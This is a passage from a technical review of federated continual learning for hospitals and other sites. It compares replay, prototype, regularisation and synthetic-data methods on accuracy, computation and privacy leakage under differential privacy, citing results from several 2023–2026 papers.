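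Averaging across hospitals gives less protection than it seems to, because each hospital can subtract its own contribution. *Rethinking Model Aggregation for Federated Learning with Domain Skew* (2026) describes this attack for equally weighted clients. If two hospitals contribute to an average of (0.4, 0.6) and one of them contributed (0.2, 0.8), it can calculate that the other contributed (0.6, 0.4). PRO weights hospitals by their number of examples, but it also shares the total count, so the same subtraction works. Secure aggregation cannot prevent this, since the attack uses only the final average and the attacker's own data.

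An attacker with a feature vector and the encoder can try to recover the input by searching for an image with the same features. In *Federated Class-Incremental Learning with Hierarchical Generative Prototypes*, searching for an image that matched features drawn from a client's prototype produced only a shapeless, noisy image. *PROTEAN* (2025), which deals with attacks on computer networks, reports that inverting a shared prototype recovers the average profile of a type of attack, not any individual record. If a class has only one record, however, its average profile is that record.

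*Rethinking Model Aggregation for Federated Learning with Domain Skew* also inverted the features of single images, which makes its prototype results easier to judge. The table gives the visual similarity between reconstruction and reference on two image collections, on a scale where 1 means identical:

| What the attacker inverted | Office-Caltech-10 | PACS |
|---|---|---|
| Features of one image | 0.207 | 0.235 |
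| One client's prototype | 0.209 | 0.229 |
| Combined prototype of several clients | 0.197 | 0.249 |

The search did no better on single images than on averages, so its failure is weak evidence that averaging protects anyone. An attacker who trained a decoder on public scans might do much better.

The paper's own method uploads mixtures $g = (1-\alpha)r + \alpha s$ of a record's features $r$ and a class prototype $s$, with $\alpha$ drawn at random. Reconstructions from these mixtures were the least similar to the originals, but the attack treated the mixtures as ordinary features. The server knows $s$, so it only needs to guess one number, $\alpha$, to recover $r$.

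### How much noise a prototype needs

Differential privacy can protect a prototype if the client first shortens any feature vector longer than a maximum length $R$ to that length. Replacing one of $n$ records then moves the mean by at most $2R/n$. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this bound to set the amount of noise to add in *Taming Noise-Induced Prototype Degradation for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning*. They point out that earlier methods often had no formal guarantee because they added noise without shortening the vectors or fully accounting for repeated releases.

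The standard Gaussian mechanism, which applies when ε is below 1, adds noise to each coordinate with standard deviation

$$s = \frac{2R}{n}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

Take $R = 1$, 512 coordinates, ε just under 1 and δ = 0.00001. The square root is then about 4.84. The total length of the noise is about $\sqrt{512} \approx 22.6$ times the noise in one coordinate:

| Records in the class | Largest change from one record | Noise per coordinate | Total length of the noise |
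|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 44 |

Each class mean has a length of at most 1, so two means can be at most 2 apart. With 500 records, the prototype remains usable because the noise spreads over 512 directions and amounts to only 0.02 along the line between two class means. With five records, the noise is 1.9 along every line, which is too large for the prototype to be usable.

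Wang and colleagues add less noise to the coordinates that best distinguish the classes and more to the others. By their formulas, selecting a fifth of the coordinates cuts the noise in them to about 0.55 times the usual amount, before counting the privacy budget used by the selection. For a class with five examples, each selected coordinate would still have noise of about 1.1.

Pooling cases helps more. If 100 hospitals have five cases each and every hospital adds its own noise, the noise in the average is 1.9/√100 = 0.19 per coordinate. If they use secure aggregation and together add only the noise that the mean of all 500 cases requires, the noise falls to 0.02. A hospital with the first five cases of a new virus would have to wait for the others before it could share a useful private prototype.

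These figures assume that one mean is released once. PRO would also have to protect the mean squares, which would require more noise or use more of the privacy budget. The PRO paper makes no formal privacy claim.

### DP-FedEPC for chest X-rays

Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal (2026), in *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification*, combine prototypes with differentially private training in a method called DP-FedEPC. Each hospital keeps up to 20 feature vectors per class, along with the scores the network gave them, and trains later versions of the classifier to reproduce those scores. Elastic weight consolidation limits changes to important weights, which should also slow drift. Hospitals add noise to their training gradients and to the class means and weight-importance values they send to the server, but not to the stored feature vectors, which stay at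 the hospital.

The experiment divided a public collection of chest X-rays from one hospital among four simulated sites. The sites first learned six findings, such as an enlarged heart, then added two more in each of two later tasks. The table gives the AUC, in per cent, for ranking scans with a finding above scans without it:

| Version | AUC | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, task by task | 80.4 | 9.7 |
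| Weight consolidation only | 85.0 | 3.8 |
| Prototypes only | 84.3 | 4.1 |
| Both, no noise | 86.2 | 2.0 |
| Both, noise multiplier 0.5 | 85.9 | 2.2 |
| Both, noise multiplier 1.0 | 84.6 | 3.0 |
| Training on all tasks together | 86.8 | 1.2 |

The noise reduced accuracy only slightly, but it is unclear how much protection it provided. Sinhal and colleagues give ε only as "in the single-digit range", which could mean a strong guarantee or almost none.

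As the training is described, the privacy guarantee also doesn't cover the patients whose scans helped form the prototypes. The noise hides the influence of one record in a batch of 32, but every record's loss includes the prototype term, so changing one of those older scans can change all 32 gradients at once.

Those patients are also exposed if someone steals the stored vectors. A hospital finds its prototypes by sorting a class's feature vectors into up to 20 groups. If it has 20 or fewer scans of a disease, each group can contain just one patient's data. Sinhal and colleagues acknowledge that prototypes may leak information and call stronger protection for them an open problem.

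### Stable-list replay for text

Shihab, Al Ahsan and Sharma (2026), in *Canonicalized Stable-List Replay for Private Federated Continual Learning over Language-Model Embeddings*, aim to hide a client's entire contribution, not just one record. A frozen language model turns each client's text into vectors. The client then releases a short list of candidate summaries of these vectors instead of a single noisy summary. Each candidate is a normal distribution with a mean and a spread. In some settings, producing a list that contains a good summary takes less data or noise than producing a single good one.

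The lists have no common order, so one client's first summary may correspond to another's third. The server matches the summaries using public sentences, such as sentences from Wikipedia, as anchors. It computes how probable each anchor's vector is under each summary's distribution and groups summaries with similar results. It then combines each group's means, spreads and labels, with added noise, and draws vectors from the combined distributions for clients to replay.

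If any two summaries that belong in different groups differ clearly at a fraction $p$ of possible anchors, then

$$m \ge \frac{1}{p}\ln\frac{N^2}{\eta}$$

random anchors are enough to tell $N$ summaries apart with probability at least $1 - \eta$. With $p = 0.4$, 1,000 summaries and η = 0.01, that is 47 anchors. In a test on news articles, accuracy stopped improving at about 50.

Shihab and colleagues tested the method at ε = 4 and δ = 0.00001, in a task-incremental setting. The entries are accuracies in per cent, except for OntoNotes, where they are F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of names found:

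| Dataset | Best other private method | Stable-list replay | Non-private reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | 57.4 | 62.1 | 63.5 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 48.6 | 53.8 | 56.4 |
| OntoNotes (names in text) | 43.0 | 48.6 | 50.8 |
| MultiWOZ (dialogue) | 49.9 | 53.8 | 56.0 |

Matching mattered a great deal. On AG News, random matching gave 54.2%, and the best method that compared the summaries directly gave 58.5%.

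The value of ε covers only the released summaries. Clients also train a small classifier on their real text and send its updates to the server, and the experiments' privacy budget doesn't include those updates. An attacker could study the updates instead of the protected summaries. To protect the whole system, clients would have to add noise to the updates too, which would use more privacy budget.

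## How the options compare on accuracy, cost and disclosure

Every form of replay requires someone to keep or disclose information about old records, so it is worth using only if it improves accuracy. The natural baseline is a federation that keeps no old data, real or synthetic, and protects old knowledge by changing how the model trains.

### Training without a memory

FedEWC is the federated version of elastic weight consolidation. After each task, a client estimates how much every weight $w_i$ matters to that task by computing $F_i$, the average squared derivative of the model's log-probabilities with respect to that weight. During the next task it minimises

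$$L(w) = L_{\text{new}}(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^*)^2,$$

where $w^*$ are the weights from the end of the old task. In the earlier two-weight example, the prediction for task A depends only on $w_1$. The penalty therefore holds $w_1$ near 1 and leaves $w_2$ free, and training on task B ends at (1, −1), which fits both tasks. In a federation, though, a hospital without tuberculosis patients can't tell which weights matter for recognising tuberculosis.

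FedSSI, from Kang and colleagues' *Rehearsal-Free Continual Federated Learning with Synergistic Synaptic Intelligence* (2024), tries to fix this. It credits a weight whenever a change in that weight lowers the loss. If the derivative for a weight is −0.5 and the weight rises by 0.1, the credit is 0.05. Each client collects these credits while training a separate model that it keeps pulling towards the global model, so the credits also reflect what other clients have learned. The paper reports that FedSSI is more accurate than existing methods and needs neither replay nor heavy computation.

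FedLwF, named after Learning without Forgetting, uses the same distillation on new images that Zhang and colleagues tried in their forgetting experiment. It works only to the extent that the new images resemble the old ones. The new model learns little about tuberculosis from a scan of a viral infection if the two diseases look nothing alike.

*Federated Orthogonal Training* (2023) removes the part of an update that would change the network's response to old data. A layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, so an update $\Delta W$ has no effect on an old input if $\Delta W x = 0$. The method finds the main directions of the old inputs to each layer across all clients. With these directions as the perpendicular, unit-length columns of a matrix $B$, the server replaces the combined update with

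$$\Delta W\,(I - BB^\top).$$

In the two-weight example, the old input is (1, 0), and removing that direction from an update along (1, 1) leaves (0, 1), so again only $w_2$ changes. The paper reports accuracy gains of up to 15% over earlier methods and 27% less forgetting. But each task uses up some directions, which leaves fewer for later tasks, and a rare disease may contribute too little to the main directions to be protected.

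### Real images against synthetic ones

Qi and colleagues compared FedCBDR with methods from most of these families, using five clients and β = 0.5. These are accuracies on CIFAR-100 in per cent:

| Method | What it replays | 5 tasks | 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no protection | Nothing | 16.8 | 9.4 |
| FedEWC | Nothing | 20.7 | 11.7 |
| FedLwF | Nothing | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| TARGET | Synthetic images | 33.5 | 21.1 |
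| LANDER | Synthetic images | 47.6 | 33.5 |
| Re-Fed | Real exemplars | 38.4 | 39.5 |
| FedCBDR | Real exemplars | 49.8 | 46.5 |

The best replay method beat the best method without a memory by 13 points with five tasks and by 21 with ten, but some replay methods did no better than distillation alone. FedLwF, which uses distillation, beat TARGET with both five and ten tasks, although Zhang and colleagues found the opposite in their own paper. TARGET scored about the same in both papers, but FedLwF scored 27.6% in theirs and 37.1% here, so the ranking may depend on how carefully each group tuned the simpler method.

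Real exemplars don't always beat synthetic images. With five tasks, LANDER, which replays synthetic images, was nine points ahead of the exemplar method Re-Fed and two points behind FedCBDR, another exemplar method. The gap with FedCBDR was smaller than the variation between runs. When the data was more evenly divided (β = 1), LANDER was slightly ahead of FedCBDR and more than seven points ahead of Re-Fed. FedCBDR's exemplar selection alone, without the loss that favours old examples, reached 47.7% at β = 0.5, level with LANDER. LANDER fell behind both exemplar methods with ten tasks, possibly because its images of early classes had by then been through more rounds of copying.

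The number of stored images matters as much as whether they are real. In the five-task test, FedCBDR reached 40.1% with 500 exemplars per task, 49.7% with 1,000 and 55.9% with 1,500. Re-Fed reached 33.9%, 38.4% and 47.8% with the same numbers of exemplars. LANDER generated 10,240 synthetic images per task and reached 47.1% in the same test. A hospital allowed to keep only a few scans might therefore do better with synthetic ones, if it can handle the computation. Qi and colleagues point out that training LANDER's generator takes more computation than training the federated model.

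### What each method costs a client

Kang and colleagues measured costs as well as accuracy when they compared ReSCENE, which keeps condensed images on the server, with eight other methods. They used 20 clients, ten of them in each round, and split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks. Computation is the total for all clients over the whole run, in quadrillions of arithmetic operations:

| Method | Accuracy, β = 1 (%) | Accuracy, β = 0.1 (%) | Client computation | Stored per client (MB) | Upload per round (MB) |
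|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 8.2 | 5.8 | 33 | 45 | 45 |
| FedEWC | 8.3 | 5.8 | 35 | 135 | 45 |
| FedLwF | 23.6 | 9.0 | 43 | 90 | 45 |
| TARGET | 24.9 | 8.5 | 84 | 359 | 45 |
| MFCL | 26.8 | 13.4 | 132 | 98 | 45 |
| GLFC | 20.9 | 17.8 | 203 | 114 | 45 |
| Re-Fed | 34.7 | 29.6 | 146 | 57 | 45 |
| FedCBDR | 41.8 | 34.2 | 933 | 229 | 45 |
| ReSCENE | 50.7 | 44.9 | 27 | 45 | 1.2 |

FedEWC tripled storage, because each client also keeps the old weights and an importance value for each, but it was barely more accurate than plain averaging. Both scored at most 0.1% on every task but the last. FedLwF adds little overhead and helps when clients have similar data, but it lost most of its advantage at β = 0.1, where their data differ more.

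The computation figure for FedCBDR, 28 times that of plain averaging, is too high. It is consistent with every client storing 150 images per class, or 15,000 images by the end, but CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, an average of 25 per client. If every client kept all the images it had ever seen, training would take about 5.5 times as much computation as plain averaging. A limit of 150 images per class would have let FedCBDR's clients keep nearly everything at β = 1, yet the method still finished nine points behind ReSCENE, so limited memory can't explain that gap. Kang and colleagues attribute it to averaging models that clients have trained on small, skewed datasets, which ReSCENE avoids by training one model on the server.

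ReSCENE moves computation from the clients to the server without reducing the total. Over a full run on CIFAR-10, the clients and server together used about 193 quadrillion operations, nearly six times as many as plain averaging and 2.7 times as many as Re-Fed. The method suits a company that has a large data centre and uses phones as clients, but a group of hospitals would have to pay for the server.

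The methods also differ in accuracy when no new classes arrive. In one test, the model had to recognise the same 31 kinds of office object while the source of the photographs changed, similar to a hospital switching to a new scanner. Plain averaging reached 35.8% accuracy, FedEWC 33.9%, FedLwF 40.0%, FedCBDR 52.6% and ReSCENE 66.2%.

### Equal buffers and equal privacy budgets

The methods in these comparisons store very different numbers of images, so Kang and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10 at β = 0.5 with about 10,000 replay images for each method. ReSCENE reached 68.0%, Re-Fed 50.7%, GLFC 40.7%, FedCBDR 32.9% and TARGET 19.6%. GLFC gained five points because its usual buffers hold only 4,000 images in total. FedCBDR, which usually has 30,000, lost 14 points and dropped below GLFC. Qi and colleagues concluded that balanced selection beats unbalanced selection at any buffer size,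 but here FedCBDR did worst of the three methods that use real exemplars.

The methods store the same total number of images, but ReSCENE's server trains on all 10,000 together, while each client in the other methods trains on about 500. ReSCENE's images start from real ones by default and are sent to the server, whereas the other methods' exemplars never leave their owners.

In another test, Kang and colleagues held privacy roughly constant by giving four methods the same ε per task. They added noise to ReSCENE's condensation and to the other methods' local training. With ε = 3.26 on CIFAR-10, ReSCENE reached 44.0% accuracy, FedCBDR 24.1%, Re-Fed 18.8% and plain averaging 12.6%. The gap was smaller on handwritten digits, where FedCBDR reached 71.5% and ReSCENE 80.3%.

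This test favors the exemplar methods. ReSCENE uses each real image in only one task, but a client may replay an exemplar in all five tasks. By basic composition, that exemplar's total ε could reach 16.3. With equal totals, Re-Fed and FedCBDR would need more noise and would probably fall further behind.

### The same methods in three papers

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *HERO*, built a benchmark because papers on federated continual learning change the data, the clients, the order of tasks and the memory all at once. Their ten methods run on identical data streams. One of their settings matches tests in the other two papers fairly closely, with CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 and the same task order for all clients. These are final accuracies in per cent:

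| | Qi and colleagues | Kang and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | 5 | 20, ten per round | 20, five per round |
| Rounds per task | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| Passes over local data per round | 2 | 20 | 5 |
| Plain averaging | 7.2 | 5.8 | 29.4 |
| TARGET | 13.6 | 8.5 | 27.3 |
| MFCL | – | 13.4 | 36.8 |
| LANDER | 27.8 | – | 35.5 |
| GLFC | – | 17.8 | 41.1 |
| Re-Fed (Re-Fed+ in the last column) | 29.3 | 29.6 | 39.5 |
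| FedCBDR | 45.1 | 34.2 | 45.9 |

If all five clients take part in every round, each client in Qi and colleagues' test makes 200 passes over its data per task. The average client in Kang and colleagues' test also makes 200, but it makes 20 passes between averaging steps instead of two, which gives the clients' models more time to drift apart. FedCBDR scored 11 points lower in Kang and colleagues' test, while Re-Fed scored the same in both, so no single correction makes the two columns comparable.

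Experiments within one paper give a better idea of what each choice does. In Qi and colleagues' comparison, LANDER lost 14 points when the number of tasks rose from five to ten. When Kang and colleagues increased the number of clients on CIFAR-10 from 20 to 100, and the number taking part in each round from ten to 70, MFCL fell from 35.9% to 20.3% and FedCBDR fell from 46.8% to 40.1%. FedCBDR lost 14 points with a smaller buffer, a drop as large as many of the gaps that papers present as progress.

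### Which rankings hold

The benchmark varies two things separately. The parameter α, which plays the role of β, controls how unevenly the clients share each class, and ρ controls how much the order of tasks differs between clients. These are final accuracies on CIFAR-100 in per cent:

| Method | Even data, same order | Skewed data | Different orders | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 37.4 | 29.4 | 27.6 | 22.7 |
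| TARGET | 32.8 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 25.4 |
| LANDER | 43.2 | 35.5 | 34.2 | 33.8 |
| GLFC | 50.1 | 41.1 | 39.9 | 32.6 |
| Re-Fed+ | 47.9 | 39.5 | 38.6 | 36.2 |
| FedCBDR | 53.9 | 45.9 | 41.1 | 39.7 |
| TagFed | 50.7 | 44.1 | 45.5 | 42.8 |

FedCBDR is the most accurate method when all clients learn tasks in the same order. When the orders differ, it falls behind TagFed, which traces tasks and uses distillation, and LGA, a later method from the designer of GLFC. The gap is similar for the worst-served tenth of clients (two of the 20). With both skewed data and different task orders, their accuracy was 35.9% under TagFed and 31.9% under FedCBDR. On average, skewed data lowered their accuracy more than different orders did, but different orders caused more forgetting.

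Nguyen and colleagues write that the specialised methods consistently beat plain averaging, but on CIFAR-100 TARGET trailed it in three of the four settings.

The percentages are hard to reconcile with other work. A model that remembers only the last of ten tasks can score at most 10%. Plain averaging scored below that in the other two papers, but 37.4% here. By the benchmark's definitions, final accuracy plus forgetting equals the average of the best accuracy on each task. For plain averaging, this comes to 94.6% in the easiest setting and 95.5% in the hardest, although skewed data normally make new classes harder to learn. In Kang and colleagues' tests, plain averaging reached 82% on the newest task at β = 1 and 58% at β = 0.1. Until someone explains the difference, the order of the methods is safer to use than the size of the gaps.

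A few orderings recur. LANDER beats TARGET in every test that includes both. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, the best method using real exemplars beats the best one using images synthesised from the shared model in all three papers. FedCBDR beats Re-Fed on CIFAR-100 in all three, but on CIFAR-10 Kang and colleagues found Re-Fed ahead at every level of skew. GLFC's rank varies the most. It is near the top in the benchmark's easiest setting but below FedLwF in Kang and colleagues' test at β = 1.

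The benchmark has no results yet for FedSSI or orthogonal training, which it lists as extensions. It also gives every client some data from every task, so it can't show which method works best for a clinic that has no data from one of the tasks.

### Who holds the memory and who can see it

| Type of memory | What the federation keeps | Where it is and who can see it | Formal guarantee | Removing one person's data |
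|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Old weights, importance values or input directions | Clients, or the server for orthogonal training | Only if training is private | Retraining or unlearning |
| Local exemplars | Real records | On the client; only the owner sees them | Only if training is private, and each replay adds to ε | Delete the file; traces stay in the model |
| Encoded exemplars | One compressed vector per record | On the client; a thief with the decoder could restore them | None so far | Delete the vector; traces stay in the class average and the model |
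| Condensed images | Synthetic images fitted to real ones | On the client in ECoral; on the server in ReSCENE | Yes, in ReSCENE's private version | Hard, because many images reflect the same averages |
| Generators trained on clients' data | Network weights | On the client in DCFL; the server also sees them in FedCIL | Yes, if training adds enough noise | Retraining, which needs the other old records |
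| Images synthesised from the shared model | Images or a generator | Server and all clients | Same as for the shared model and its stored statistics | Retrain the model and synthesise again |
| Prototypes | Class means, often with spreads and counts | Server and, in PRO, all clients | Yes, with capped vectors and noise, but small classes become unusable | Subtract the record; anyone with the old mean can then work it out |

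Orthogonal training and weight penalties store no images, but their directions and importance values still come from patients' records. The global model can also reveal records under every option in the table.

Researchers rarely measure this leakage alongside accuracy. The main results tables of the three comparisons include no results from privacy attacks, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that their benchmark does not replace a privacy analysis or an account of communication costs. *Resource Constrained Federated Continual Learning* tests existing methods under limits on memory, computation and labelled data, but not on disclosure.

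Wang and colleagues made one of the few measurements of how much prototypes leak by attacking FedProto, which shares class means, on digit datasets. They assumed that training records lie closer to their class's prototype than other records do. Without added noise, the attack had an AUC of 61%, where guessing gives 50%. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of outside records, it identified 6% of the training records, with a standard deviation of 7 points. This is a modest leak on average, but FedProto doesn't replay its prototypes, so the test doesn't measure what replay would add.

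Studies of other types of memory use different datasets and attacks. The attack that detected 43% of records after data-free distillation targeted deliberately mislabelled images, so comparing that figure with Wang and colleagues' 6% would overstate the relative privacy risk of synthetic images.

### Choosing by what each site may disclose

In the welding experiment of Eslaminia and colleagues, where a new site joined after the founders had gone offline, prototypes and retained records did about equally well, so privacy rules could decide between them. The researchers also ran a version in which the new conditions arrived with correct labels, so that the only difference between their own options was the evidence about old conditions. The entries are shares of test records classified correctly:

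| Option | Old conditions | New conditions | What the rules must allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.560 | 0.979 | Use of the model |
| Distillation | 0.707 | 0.956 | Use of the model |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.809 | 0.935 | Founders release importance values |
| Prototypes | 0.909 | 0.909 | Founders release class means |
| Retained records | 0.924 | 0.906 | New site keeps three records per old condition |
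| Both | 0.931 | 0.905 | Both of these |

The last three again differ by less than one test record. A clinic that must delete its scans would use prototypes from the founding hospitals. If those hospitals refuse to release class means, the clinic would need permission to keep a few scans of its own.

The gap between these options and the rest is larger, but memory may not explain all of it. Unlike the two rival methods, the replay versions also froze the first layer and the parts of the last layer that recognise old conditions. Freezing those parts of the last layer without using any data from old conditions reached only 0.655, so freezing them was not enough on its own.

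The option of retained records is also less private than Eslaminia and colleagues suggest. They describe it as suitable when founders release "nothing" apart from the model and some screening constants. But the founders must also leave the new site a small network for each old condition, trained to reconstruct feature vectors from that condition. Each network learned from only 18 records. A network can memorise that few, and the study didn't test whether an attacker could recover them.
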